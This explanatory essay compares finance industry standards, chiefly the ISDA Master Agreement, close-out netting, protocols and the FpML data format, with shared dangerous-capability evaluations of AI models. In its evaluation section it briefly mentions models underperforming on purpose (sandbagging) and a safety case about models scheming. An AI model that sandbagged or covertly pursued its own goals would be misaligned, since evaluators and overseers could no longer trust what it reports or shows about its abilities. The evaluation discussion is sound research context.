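# Finance industry standards as models for shared AI capability evaluations

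## Why competing firms share standards, and what an AI capability test is

Finance industry standards are published specifications, such as the wording of a contract or the layout of a trade record, that banks and other financial firms agree to follow when they deal with one another. Firms that compete for the same clients wrote many of them together, usually through a consortium, an organisation in which rivals build something that all of them will use. Some of these systems have run for decades and serve almost their whole market, but one failed and the market had to replace it.

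AI companies now face a similar question. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models ("labs", for short) each have their own way of testing those models for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that the three had a financial precedent in mind, the self-regulatory body that oversees US brokers and investment firms.

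### A swap and its counterparty

Several of the finance standards developed around over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives. These are contracts that two firms agree directly with each other, not through an exchange, and their value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The most common kind is the interest rate swap.

Suppose a furniture maker has borrowed $10 million at an interest rate that moves with the market, and its owners worry that the rate will climb. They sign a five-year swap with a bank. Each year the furniture maker owes the bank a fixed 4% of $10 million, or $400,000, and the bank owes the furniture maker the market rate on the same sum. They settle only the difference. If the market rate is 5%, the bank owes $500,000, so it pays the furniture maker $100,000. If the rate is 3%, the furniture maker pays the bank $100,000. Either way, the furniture maker's borrowing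 costs 4%. The $10 million, which traders call the notional amount, is used only to calculate the payments and never changes hands under the swap. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, defines a swap in its statistical *Glossary* as an exchange of payment streams on a notional amount for a set period.

Each side of the trade is the other's counterparty, and each depends on the other for years. If the bank collapses after three years, with the market rate at 5% and likely to stay there, the furniture maker loses two more payments of $100,000. It can buy the same protection elsewhere, but only at the new price, so it loses roughly $200,000, a small fraction of the trade's $10 million notional amount. The same gap exists across the market. *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), a digest of BIS figures by the International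 Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the market's trade body, reports that interest rate swaps had a notional amount of $545.0 trillion at the end of 2025. Their gross market value, which reflects what it would cost to replace them, was $15.1 trillion.

Before two firms trade a swap, they have to agree on the fixed rate, how to work out the market rate, what counts as a default, and what one side can claim if the other fails. Scott O'Malia, ISDA's chief executive, dates the first swap to a 1981 deal between IBM and the World Bank. He recalled in 2019 that early swaps had no agreed definitions or standard terms, and two firms could spend weeks or even months settling the most general wording. Each firm then had to start again with its next counterparty.

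### Why rivals want a common system, and why they hesitate to build one

If every pair of firms needs its own arrangement, a market of n firms needs n(n − 1)/2 of them, because each firm deals with n − 1 others and each arrangement covers two firms. If all the firms join one common arrangement instead, each joins once, so there are n connections. The two totals are equal for three firms, but six firms need 15 pairwise arrangements or six connections, and twenty firms need 190 or 20. A twenty-first firm adds twenty pairwise arrangements or one connection. BIS (2021) used the same arithmetic to argue for connecting countries' payment systems through a single scheme.

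The formula slightly overstates the savings from a shared contract. Each firm has to learn the text only once, but each pair must still sign it. *Interoperability between payment systems across borders* (Boar, Claessens and colleagues, 2021) found that links between pairs of payment systems are cheap to set up but become unwieldy as they multiply. A common platform needs the largest initial investment and creates a single point of failure, but it is the most efficient option in the long run.

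Sharing has a second attraction, which economists call a network effect: each new user makes a system, such as a telephone network, more valuable to those already on it. Katz and Shapiro (1985) model this effect in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*. A customer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that customer on its own, y is the number of users on its network, and v(y) rises with y at a decreasing rate. If two sellers offer otherwise identical products on separate networks, one with 80 users and the other with 20, both can find buyers only if the larger seller charges v(80) − v(20) more. If the networks connect, y becomes 100 for both, so every customer has a more valuable product but the larger seller loses its premium.

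Katz and Shapiro concluded that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society. Small or little-known firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it leaves society worse off. The firms' combined incentive to make their products compatible is weaker than society's. This simple model covers firms selling to the public, and it probably overstates how much banks would resist compatibility. Swap dealers are one another's customers, so a large dealer that refuses common terms also lengthens its own negotiations.

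Firms that all want a common system would each still prefer the others to pay for it, which is known as the free rider problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, it arises when each member of a group benefits mainly from what the others contribute, would spend more on contributing than it personally gained by doing so, and can hardly change the total by itself. David Hume argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse and "would lay the whole burden on others".

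Standards bodies therefore have two jobs, which Simcoe's *Governing the Anti-commons* (2013) distinguishes. Coordination means getting firms to adopt an existing standard, and provision means getting someone to write it and keep it up to date. A standard can do well on coordination but badly on provision. For 10BaseT, an early standard for office computer networks, researchers compared product catalogues with the technical committee's attendance lists. Of the 245 firms that built products to the standard, 71 had attended meetings, and fewer still had made substantive contributions.

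Simcoe lists several ways around this problem. Large firms may carry the cost because they gain most from a bigger market; IBM reportedly spent $500 million on standards work in 2005. Firms may also contribute in the hope of getting their own technology written into the standard, though this also causes disputes. A small founding group with similar interests can write the first version and open it to others later, as the founders of USB and Bluetooth did. Governments can also step in, which Simcoe thinks works best where the gains from agreeing are large and it matters little which option is chosen, as with codes for identifying companies or the side of the road to drive on.

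Simcoe relies on big firms to pay for the common system, but in Katz and Shapiro's model big firms resist it. Which a big firm does presumably depends on whether it makes its money from the growth of the whole market or from customers who cannot easily leave.

The furniture maker's swap could involve all five kinds of shared system that the finance record offers for study:

- A contract: the ISDA Master Agreement is a standard text that governs all the swaps between two firms.
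- A data format: FpML is a set of rules for writing down a trade so that both firms' computers can read it.
- A message network: SWIFT carries the payment instructions that banks send one another.
- An identifier: the Legal Entity Identifier is a code by which regulators can see exactly which company is party to a trade.
- A published rate: LIBOR, an average of banks' own estimates of what it would cost them to borrow, was for decades the usual market rate in swaps like this one.

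### The steps of a dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause catastrophic harm, such as through a biological or cyber attack, or seriously help someone else do so. Much of the public description of how labs run these tests comes from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit through which six large AI companies work together on safety. Details vary by lab, but most evaluations follow seven steps.

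1. The evaluators describe a *threat*: who might do harm, by what route, and where that person would get stuck. In an example that recurs in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a novice wants to make a biological weapon and lacks hands-on laboratory skill.
2. They turn the sticking point into a *task*. They can put written questions about biology to the model, which is quick and gives a partial picture. Or they can have novices work through a simulated version of the process with the model's help, which takes far longer and gives stronger evidence.
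3. They obtain *model access*. To find the upper limit of what a model can do, testers usually want the version that exists after the lab has trained it to follow instructions and before the lab has added safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends. Outsiders trying to repeat a lab's test often struggle to get a near-identical version, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in a report on third-party assessments.
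4. They do the *elicitation*, the work of bringing out the model's full ability with better prompts, extra training and useful tools. The software, tools and time limits within which the model works are the harness, and a poor harness produces a low score from a capable model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) contains a sensible rule for this step: match the effort to the skill of the attacker in the threat, and write the plan down in advance.
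5. They carry out the *scoring*, which nearly always involves a comparison. In an uplift study one group works with the model and a control group has only web search, and the gap between the groups is the model's contribution. Testers also need to check that a low score reflects inability. The model may have refused to answer, or may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.
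6. The lab compares the result with a *threshold*, a level of capability that it fixed beforehand and would consider intolerable without safeguards.
7. The lab makes a *decision*. If the model has reached the threshold, the lab adds safeguards, judges the risk that remains, and then releases the model or holds it back.

### Measuring and deciding

The first five of these steps, from threat to scoring, are measurement. After them, someone can report what the model did and under what conditions. Choosing a threat takes judgement, but it doesn't involve judging any particular model. The threshold and the decision concern release.

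It is easy to mistake setting a threshold for measurement, because the lab writes the threshold in the units of the test. Checking whether a score has passed the threshold is measurement, but setting it means choosing how much risk to accept, which no test result can settle. Suppose two labs run the same uplift study and get the same result: novices complete 25% of the steps with web search and 40% with the model. The labs agree about what the model can do, but one that set its threshold at an uplift of ten percentage points has to add safeguards, while one that set it at twenty can release the model as it is.

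A score is also not a forecast of harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, defines dangerous capability as only the potential for harm. Actual harm also depends on where the lab deploys the model, what the user intends and which outputs the lab filters. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly cautions that although capability is easier to measure than risk, a threshold based on capability alone may miss how people would use the system after release.

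Labs already agree on the general scheme. Their safety policies consist largely of "if-then" commitments, under which reaching a set capability triggers a set response. But according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the big developers all tie deployment to thresholds but differ substantially in how they define and test them. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes many thresholds for leaving unclear whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert. It also criticizes most labs for comparing a new model with existing AI models rather than with what people manage without AI, because danger can then grow in increments that each look acceptable.

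Results can also be inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers announced either that a new model had triggered an early-warning alert or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. Labs have to decide what to do when they cannot rule this out, and two careful labs could decide differently.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether an AI company's safety evidence affected its decision to release a model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) for the claim that its models could not yet scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals of their own. Google had cited the document when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had played a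 part in the release decision or was a piece of research.

A standard swap contract leaves each bank free to quote its own fixed rate. If banks had agreed on that rate too, they would have stopped competing on price. Labs can likewise share a way of measuring models and still make their own choices about release. Agreeing on when to release would be a much larger step for competitors, because they would be deciding together what reaches the market. The finance record can therefore help show which of the seven steps labs could share, as banks shared their contracts, formats, networks, codes and rates, and under what conditions.

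## The ISDA Master Agreement: one contract for a whole market

The ISDA Master Agreement, the standard contract for OTC derivatives, grew out of a paperwork problem in the early 1980s, when each swap dealer (a bank that traded swaps as a business) had its own contract. The contracts differed even on how to determine LIBOR, according to *Landmark development*, a history of the agreement on the trade site Risk.net. In ISDA's *Starting Out* (2025), a discussion among people who worked in the early market, George Handjinicolaou recalls learning what a swap was at the World Bank in 1983 by deciphering a telex of about 200 pages that documented one trade.

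Traders agreed swaps verbally, sent a confirmation, and left the contract for later, sometimes months later. Some swaps ran their full course before the two sides had signed anything. If one side had failed in the meantime, nobody could have been sure what the other was entitled to. Each firm's lawyers defended their own wording mostly because they were used to it, and the dealers were reluctant to change a word for fear they might "undo the magic".

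### From a dictionary to a contract

In March 1984, representatives of ten dealers met in Palm Beach, Florida, and agreed to try to create a single standard form. According to ISDA's fortieth-anniversary history, *Marking a Milestone* (2025), the group tried to merge the members' own contracts, but the draft looked too much like one firm's document, and the objections nearly ended the project.

The dealers then hired the New York law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore. Jeffrey Golden and Dan Cunningham, who did the drafting, decided to write something that nobody could mistake for a rival's contract. They took the parts that existing agreements had in common and compiled a list of defined terms that any firm could use in its own document. The list came out in May 1985 as the 26-page *Code of Standard Wording, Assumptions and Provisions for Swaps*.

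The dealers set up ISDA in the same month, because someone had to own the code and they did not want it to be one of them. The association had no staff, no office and no budget beyond a nominal membership fee. According to ISDA, the backlog of unsigned contracts began to shrink within weeks.

A 1986 edition of the code added standard events of default, the failures, such as a missed payment or a bankruptcy, that entitle the other side to end the trades. Groups in London and New York had been drafting full contracts with little contact, and when they met in late 1986 their versions were far apart. They settled for two forms, which ISDA published in 1987. One covered US dollar interest rate swaps under New York law. The other covered interest rate and currency swaps in fifteen currencies and let the parties choose New York or English law. The second form soon became the market standard.

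Banks still used different paperwork for different products, partly because their own departments did not want to share. Patrick de Saint-Aignan, an early ISDA chairman, recalled that Morgan Stanley's equity traders wanted to keep its bond traders out of equity swaps. The 1992 Master Agreement covered derivatives of every kind, so two firms could put all their trades under one contract. More than 100 members commented on drafts of the 2002 revision. The drafters kept the 1992 design but rewrote almost every substantive clause, and the form grew from 18 pages to 27, according to GlobalCapital's *The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement Made Simple*.

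### The parts of the contract

What people call "an ISDA" is a set of documents:

- The *printed form* contains the general terms: when each side must pay, what counts as a default, and what happens after one. It is the same for everyone.
- The *Schedule* records the choices that two particular firms have made, and any changes they want to the printed form.
- A *confirmation* gives the commercial terms of one trade, often in a page or two.
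- *Definitions booklets*, one for each type of product, supply the technical vocabulary that keeps confirmations short.
- A *credit support annex*, which is optional, sets out when one side must hand over collateral (cash or securities held against the risk of default). ISDA published the first of these in 1994.

The furniture maker and its bank would negotiate a Schedule once. After that, each new swap would need only a confirmation with the notional amount, the fixed rate and the dates.

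If the documents conflict, section 1(b) of ISDA's *2002 Master Agreement* (2002) gives the Schedule priority over the printed form, and gives a confirmation priority over both for the trade it describes. Parties can therefore change terms without editing the printed form, and a lawyer who already knows the form can go straight to the Schedule to see what is unusual about the deal.

This arrangement made agreement among rivals much easier. In 1984, accepting a common text had meant giving up one's own terms. With a Schedule, a dealer could keep the terms it cared about, as long as it could persuade each counterparty to accept them. For example, under a cross-default clause, a firm that defaults on its loans elsewhere is also in default on its swaps. Some firms want this protection and others fear it. The printed form contains the clause, but it applies only if the parties select it in the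 Schedule, where they also set how large the unpaid debt must be. ISDA's members therefore had to agree on how cross-default works, but not on whether to use it.

The definitions booklets did the same for products. Separate working groups wrote them, each at its own pace, so a dispute over equity swaps could not delay the definitions for interest rate swaps. Golden says that ISDA never tried to standardise how firms behave, and that its drafters kept the form short because length and detail can make a standard contract fail. Rick Grove, a former ISDA chief executive, says the standard wording helped the market for custom trades grow, since firms could assemble unusual deals from familiar parts.

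### How close-out netting works

The most valuable part of the printed form is close-out netting, which deals with the failure of one of the parties. Suppose A and B have many trades with each other, and B goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy is an event of default, so A may name a single date on which all the trades end. A then works out what it would lose or gain by replacing each trade at current prices, adds any sums already overdue, and sets everything B owes against everything A owes. One side then pays the other the difference.

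For example, B owes A 65 on some trades and A owes B 50 on others, so A has a net gain of 15. B's estate pays creditors 40% of what they are owed.

| | Without netting | With netting |
|---|---|---|
| A pays B | 50 | 0 |
| A claims from B | 65 | 15 |
| A receives 40% of its claim | 26 | 6 |
| A's final position | −24 | +6 |
| Loss against the true position of +15 | 39 | 9 |

Without netting, A must pay its own debt in full but collects only part of B's. In general, if B owes X, A owes a smaller sum Y, and B's estate pays a fraction r of what it owes, A loses (1 − r)X without netting and (1 − r)(X − Y) with it. Netting saves A (1 − r)Y, which here is 60% of 50, or 30.

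That 30 comes from B's other creditors. Without netting, the estate would have taken in 50 and paid out 26, but with netting it takes in nothing and pays out 6. A country that enforces netting therefore puts derivatives counterparties ahead of the failed firm's other creditors. The usual justification is that smaller losses for counterparties make it less likely that one dealer's failure will cause another to fail.

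Two features of the contract support this result. First, Section 1(c) makes the printed form, the Schedule and all the confirmations a single agreement, to stop an insolvency official from cherry-picking, which means enforcing the trades that favour the failed firm and abandoning the rest. Second, the contract sets a method for valuing the trades. The founders did not want to prove their losses in court, which is slow and expensive, as Golden recalled in *ISDA and ADR* (2020). The early documents therefore required the surviving party to ask leading dealers what they would charge to take over the failed firm's side, and to use their quotations. Quotations are hard to get in a disorderly market, so in 2002 ISDA broadened the method. The surviving party may now also use market data and, in some circumstances, its own models. It must act in good faith and use commercially reasonable procedures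 to reach a commercially reasonable result, according to ISDA's training course on the agreement (2025).

### Netting opinions, netting laws and bank capital

Two firms can agree to net, but when one of them is bankrupt, a court applies the bankruptcy law of its country, which may override the contract. The drafters knew that their formula was untested in bankruptcy, the situation they had written it for. ISDA therefore commissioned legal opinions on whether netting would be enforceable, starting with nine countries in 1990. By the time GlobalCapital described the 2002 form, ISDA had arranged opinions on it in 36 jurisdictions.

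Where the law was an obstacle, ISDA lobbied to change it. In 1996 it published a Model Netting Act that legislatures could adapt. The process could be slow, as it was in Japan. Japanese banks had a domestic template that did not cover close-out netting, and they saw little reason to switch to a foreign contract in a foreign language. ISDA's Japan committee translated the Master Agreement in the early 1990s, and its lawyers spent years making the case to officials before parliament passed netting legislation in 1998.

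Bank regulators then supplied the strongest incentive. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international rules for banks, had decided in 1988 that banks must hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. In 1995 it recognised bilateral netting, so a bank with enforceable netting could count its net exposure to a counterparty instead of its gross exposure. In the example above, the capital required would fall from 5.2 (8% of the gross 65) to 1.2 (8% of the net 15), although the actual rules also adjust for the type of counterparty and for future price movements. Banks want to use as little capital as they can, and netting could reduce the requirement for every counterparty.

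Habib Motani, a lawyer who worked on the 1992 form, calls the Basel decision the catalyst that led more firms to adopt standard documents, despite any doubts they had. He and most of the other sources for this history worked for ISDA or its members and have some interest in how it is told, but the argument doesn't depend on their testimony. ISDA's legal opinions analyse its own contract, so a bank that insisted on its own netting clause would have to commission its own advice in every country where it had counterparties. Adopting the standard no longer depended on concern for the market as a whole, or even on how many others had already joined, because a bank gained from the first counterparty that signed.

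### Protocols: amending thousands of contracts at once

A standard contract is hard to change once it is in use, because each pair of firms has signed its own copy. ISDA faced this problem in 1998, when the euro was about to replace eleven European currencies. Tens of thousands of trades referred to marks, francs and lire, and ISDA's lawyers worried that a firm with a losing trade might argue that the contract had lost its purpose and walk away. Negotiating every amendment separately would have been impractical.

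ISDA uses protocols to amend many contracts at once. It publishes the text of an amendment, and any firm can adhere by submitting a letter. The amendment then applies to the contracts between any two firms that have both adhered. It was unclear whether this would be binding in English law, where a contract normally needs an offer from one party and an acceptance by the other. The lawyers relied on a precedent from an 1894 yacht race, in which the *Satanita* sank the *Valkyrie II*. The Court of Appeal made the *Satanita*'s owner pay compensation because both owners had agreed to the same club's rules. In the same way, firms that adhere to the same protocol are bound to one another without having dealt directly. The euro protocol had 1,139 adherents, at a time when ISDA had 407 members.

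The largest test came with the end of LIBOR, an interest rate that scandal had discredited and that UK regulators were preparing to let lapse. Under ISDA's older terms, the fallback if the rate was missing was to phone the major dealers and ask for quotes. Brattle's *Understanding IBOR Benchmark Fallbacks* points out that dealers would probably be unwilling or unable to give them once LIBOR had ended permanently. The new fallback was an overnight interest rate compounded over the relevant period, plus a fixed spread equal to the median gap between the two rates over five years.

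The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, asked ISDA for better fallbacks in July 2016, according to Linklaters' *ISDA 2020 IBOR Fallbacks Protocol becomes effective* (2021). The protocol opened in October 2020 and took effect on 25 January 2021. In a letter to a euro-area working group, ISDA (2020) warned that firms might wait to see how many others would adhere. It therefore let firms sign early, in a binding form that stayed private until the launch.

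That produced 257 signatories in 14 jurisdictions on the opening day. Most firms waited much longer. ISDA's *Countdown to New Fallbacks* (2021) reported about 5,900 by mid-January 2021, less than two weeks before the deadline. By the day after the protocol took effect, the total had passed 12,500, according to Schooling Latter (2021), then a director at the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator. Those firms could form about 78 million pairs. Few of those pairs trade with each other, but the ones that do avoided a negotiation. Brattle's list for January 2024 contains about 16,200 adherents.

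A protocol amends a contract only if both parties have signed up to it, so the share of contracts covered matters more than the number of firms that sign. Schooling Latter estimated that both parties had signed for 85% of sterling LIBOR swaps held outside clearing houses, and that at least one had signed for 99.7%. Nearly all the rest therefore lacked only one party's signature. Global Trading's *FCA strongly advises firms to be ready for the end of Libor* (2021) reported that in December 2021 the regulator expected the ISDA fallbacks to convert £3.1 trillion of these swaps, or 91% of those that remained.

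ISDA describes adherence as completely voluntary, which was formally true, but regulators had announced that the rate would end, and Schooling Latter noted that many firms had a regulatory duty to put fallbacks in place. The episode is good evidence that a protocol can spread a change across a market quickly, but weaker evidence that firms would have made the change without pressure from regulators.

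### Lehman Brothers and section 2(a)(iii)

When many firms use the same contract, they also share its ambiguities. Under section 2(a)(iii) of the Master Agreement, a party has to pay only if the other party is not in default. In the reverse of the earlier example, the trades are worth 15 to B when it goes bankrupt. If A ends the trades, it must pay B's estate 15. If A does nothing, its payments are suspended until B is no longer in default, which rarely happens once a firm is bankrupt.

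Some companies noticed this after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Four of them owed the bank's London arm money on interest rate swaps. ISDA (2012) records that they declined to end their agreements and withheld payment under section 2(a)(iii). Lehman's administrators asked the High Court in London what the clause meant. Judges in this and related cases disagreed on some important issues, and the Court of Appeal heard four appeals together in *Lomas v JFB Firth Rixson* (2012).

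The court sided with the companies and with ISDA, which had intervened in the case. Global Insolvency's *English Court of Appeal Upholds ISDA Master Agreement in LBIE Judgment* reports that the clause suspends the debt but does not cancel it. The suspension has no time limit, and a payment does not fall due merely because the swap has ended while the default continues. American courts had read the clause differently, as Reed Smith's *Section 2(a)(iii) the suspense continues* (2012) discusses. In 2009 a New York bankruptcy judge ruled that Metavante, a company that had likewise stopped paying Lehman, had to perform its obligations. The same clause thus gave different results in England and New York, the two places whose law most users choose.

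The argument for the clause is that a solvent firm should not have to keep paying a counterparty that may never pay it back, and Michael Beaton, a derivatives consultant, says this is its purpose. JD Supra's *UK Judgment Validates ISDA Master Agreement* reports a limit from the judgment, which is that the parties must count the suspended sums if they do close out. The freedom not to terminate has also done some good. When the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan collapsed in 1998, its counterparties could leave their swaps running, and ISDA's counsel in Japan says that none of the bank's derivatives were terminated.

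The Master Agreement was meant to keep disputes out of court, but many still ended up there. Golden cites research by Joanne Braithwaite of the London School of Economics, who counted 78 English decisions involving ISDA documents between January 1993 and August 2011, 60 per cent of them from 2009 to 2011. A dispute over a standard text affects every other user as well as the parties, because they all have to wait for the answer, though the answer then settles the point for all of them.

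### Slow revision and the influence of dealers

The core text is revised slowly. Ten years passed between the 1992 and 2002 forms, and ISDA's 2025 training course still taught the 2002 form, including section 2(a)(iii). A new edition doesn't replace existing contracts. Two firms that signed the 1992 form keep it until both agree to change it, and the same course still listed the 1992 forms among those in use. The signing process also modernised late, and O'Malia reported the first fully electronic negotiation between two firms, covering collateral documents, only in 2019.

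ISDA's answer is that the core is supposed to stay fixed while the parts around it change. Definitions, annexes and protocols have changed many times since 2002, and after the UK left the European Union, ISDA issued versions of the 2002 form under French and Irish law (Klementiev, 2025, *ISDA master agreement as a source of lex mercatoria*). Court rulings and netting opinions also depend on particular wording, so a rewrite would put some of them in doubt. This is a fair defence of the netting provisions, but it works less well for section 2(a)(iii), where the problem was in the core itself.

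The other common complaint is that dealers wrote the contract for dealers. All ten founders of the association were dealers, its original name was the International Swap Dealers Association, and only dealers could join until 1987. Klementiev describes its founding purpose as representing dealers and promoting swaps. Under the early valuation method, dealers also set the price of a failed trade without having to explain their quotations. Golden replies that leading dealers had their reputations and the health of the market at stake.

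Mark Brickell, ISDA's chairman from 1988 to 1992, replies more broadly that ISDA didn't keep competitors out as a medieval guild would. He says it took an "open-source approach" that let newcomers use the same documents as the founders. ISDA's protocols are also open to non-members. This openness answers the charge that the standard shut out rival dealers, but it doesn't show that customers had an equal say in the terms.

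The text itself gives customers a better defence. Most of its obligations are mutual, so a dealer that defaults faces the same consequences as a customer that defaults. Customers can also ask for changes in the Schedule, although a small firm may have little power to get them. In the *Firth Rixson* case, the clause that dealers had helped to write protected four corporate customers and left a dealer unpaid.

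## FpML: describing a trade so that any firm's computer can read it

ISDA's documents gave banks a common wording for their swaps, but in the 1990s people still typed, sent and checked each confirmation by hand. Financial products Markup Language (FpML) later gave banks a common data format. According to ISDA's *What is FpML®?*, the market went without one for so long because traders kept adding new features to their contracts, and firms feared that any fixed format would always be out of date.

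Manual processing was expensive. Cover Pages' *Financial Products Markup Language (FpML)*, an archive of announcements from those years, records an April 2001 speech by Tim Fredrickson, who ran fixed income derivatives at UBS Warburg. "Each OTC instrument is a unique document," he said, and he estimated that processing them cost $1 billion a year, enough to shut smaller firms out of the market. He was speaking at an FpML event, so the figure is best treated as a promoter's estimate.

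### How one bank's project became common property

JP Morgan started a research project on electronic derivatives trading in 1997 and brought in the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to ISDA's *History of FpML*. The two firms released a draft of FpML on 9 June 1999 and promised to license it for free. In the firms' *J.P. Morgan, PricewaterhouseCoopers propose FpML, a new e-commerce standard* (1999), a JP Morgan executive called wide adoption the most efficient way to bring electronic commerce to the bank's clients. JP Morgan was already building confirmation and valuation services on the format, and PricewaterhouseCoopers planned to use FpML in its work on clients' risks. Both firms expected to profit from services that used FpML, and those services would be worth little if other firms could not read the records.

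Rivals joined quickly, and FX Markets' *JP Morgan's FpML Language Gets Major Backers* lists Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley Dean Witter among the early supporters. JP Morgan and PricewaterhouseCoopers staff chaired both original committees, but in October 1999 eight financial firms formed a steering committee to set priorities and commit resources. WatersTechnology's *Building FpML* describes how a non-profit consortium, FpML.org, then took over the work, with a board of senior derivatives executives from the main trading firms. By April 2001 its member banks accounted for more than 80% of derivatives trading. A year later a Goldman Sachs managing director was co-chairing the standards committee with JP Morgan's Brian Lynn.

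The consortium depended on volunteers from about 30 companies, including banks and software firms. On 14 November 2001 it agreed to move the work into ISDA. Its chairman, Philippe Khuong-Huu, expected the move to speed up development and widen the range of products, according to *FpML Joins Forces with ISDA* (2001). The standards committee kept its power to approve new versions, and software vendors kept their seats on it. The consortium finished transferring its assets in January 2002. The move put the people who wrote the data format in the same organisation as the people who wrote the legal definitions. In 2002 the FpML groups for equity and credit derivatives worked alongside the ISDA groups that were revising those products' definitions.

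### A swap as a record

FpML builds on XML, a general method of labelling data with tags. The invented record below describes the furniture maker's five-year swap. Most of its field names appear in Cover Pages' *FpML 2.0 XML DTD, Display Version*, but a real record has more fields and layers.

```xml
<trade>
  <tradeDate>2005-03-11</tradeDate>
  <effectiveDate>2005-03-15</effectiveDate>
  <terminationDate>2010-03-15</terminationDate>
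  <notional>USD 10000000</notional>
  <swapStream>
    <payerPartyReference href="furnitureMaker"/>
    <receiverPartyReference href="bank"/>
    <fixedRate>0.04</fixedRate>
    <dayCountFraction>30/360</dayCountFraction>
  </swapStream>
  <swapStream>
    <payerPartyReference href="bank"/>
    <receiverPartyReference href="furnitureMaker"/>
    <floatingRateIndex>USD-LIBOR-BBA</floatingRateIndex>
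    <indexTenor>1Y</indexTenor>
    <dayCountFraction>30/360</dayCountFraction>
  </swapStream>
</trade>
```

Each "stream" is one side's payments. The party references point to entries elsewhere in the document, so each firm's details appear only once. The floating rate index identifies the market rate that the bank pays, here one-year dollar LIBOR. ISDA's *FpML 4.0 Examples* contains 28 sample trades, and the first uses the same kinds of fields for a five-year swap of 50 million Deutschmarks between Chase and Barclays.

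The day count shows why a format has to be explicit. Under 30/360, every month counts as 30 days and every year as 360, so a year's interest at 5% on $10 million is exactly $500,000. Another common convention divides the actual number of days by 360. If the bank's system used that one, it would calculate $506,944 for a 365-day year, and the two firms would expect different payments for the same trade.

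### From capture to confirmation

The bank's trader creates the record by entering the terms, a step called trade capture. The bank's other systems, such as those for measuring risk, can then read it without anyone retyping the terms.

Next, the two firms check that they have recorded the same trade. A small customer like the furniture maker would probably receive the bank's record and either accept or dispute it, which traders call affirmation. Two dealers might instead each send a record to a matching service, which compares the two field by field. If one record has a fixed rate of 4% and the other 4.1%, the service flags that field and the dealers resolve the difference. Once every field matches, the record can serve as the trade's confirmation under the ISDA Master Agreement.

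Matching will not catch a mistake that both firms have made, such as an impossible date, so FpML also has validation rules. In 2002 two computer scientists at University College London turned the working group's plain-English rules for version 1.0 into 28 automatic checks. Correct records are still difficult to write, and in August 2026 ISDA was fixing rule violations in more than ten of its own sample trades.

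### What FpML leaves out

ISDA's *Business Process Architecture* puts message transport outside FpML's scope because transport methods vary between firms. A bank can send an FpML record over any connection that it and its counterparty agree on, including a shared network such as SWIFT.

This narrow scope probably made the format easier to accept. SWIFT, Reuters and SwapsWire, a trading venture set up by firms in the swaps market, took part in the consortium in 2001. A standard that included a network would have favoured one company's network over the others. Because FpML did not include one, Reuters could use it in its own dealing service, and banks could keep the connections they had already paid for.

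The consortium also limited the first version to a few products. In November 1999 its board asked for a limited-scope standard for interest rate derivatives, according to the FpML Consortium (2001). Version 1.0 covered only swaps and forward rate agreements (contracts that fix the interest rate for a single future period). Version 2.0 added interest rate options, 3.0 added currency and equity products, and 4.0 added credit derivatives. As with ISDA's definitions booklets, a dispute over one product could not hold up the others.

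Because FpML left out transport, firms that agreed on the format still had to write extra software to connect to each other's systems. ISDA (2013) responded with a list of recommended transports and guidance for developers, but did not make any of them part of the standard.

### Drafts and versions

Working groups of volunteers write FpML, usually one group for each type of product. In 2002 ISDA asked members of the equity derivatives group to give half a day a week. A new version starts as a working draft and then becomes a "last call" draft, which people can comment on one last time before firms try it out. In the next stage, the trial recommendation, firms build software with it and report problems. It becomes a recommendation when the standards committee judges it ready for general use. The trial stage of version 2.0 lasted from January 2002 to February 2003.

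ISDA still uses this process. It published the first working draft of version 5.14 in January 2026, the last call draft in August and the recommendation in the autumn. The stages don't catch every mistake. ISDA (2026) explains that an unnecessary field was added to the fourth working draft of version 5.13 by mistake and stayed in through the final recommendation of May 2025. ISDA had to republish the recommendation without it.

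New versions are useful only if firms can move to them. Version 5.14 has no changes that conflict with the corrected 5.13, so a firm can upgrade without rebuilding its records. Version 5.0, by contrast, was not compatible with the 4 series, and ISDA supported both for a time, as the trade site DerivSource reported. Old versions can last a long time. In May 2025 ISDA republished version 5.7, which dates from 2014. Firms can add private extensions for products that the standard doesn't cover, but a counterparty has to know about an extension before its systems can process it.

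### How many firms use it

The usual figure for FpML adoption comes from a survey by ISDA (2011), in which 95% of respondents used it for trade capture and confirmation. The busiest firm reported an average of 3.255 million messages a day. Version 4.6 was the most widely used, although version 5.1 was nearly finished.

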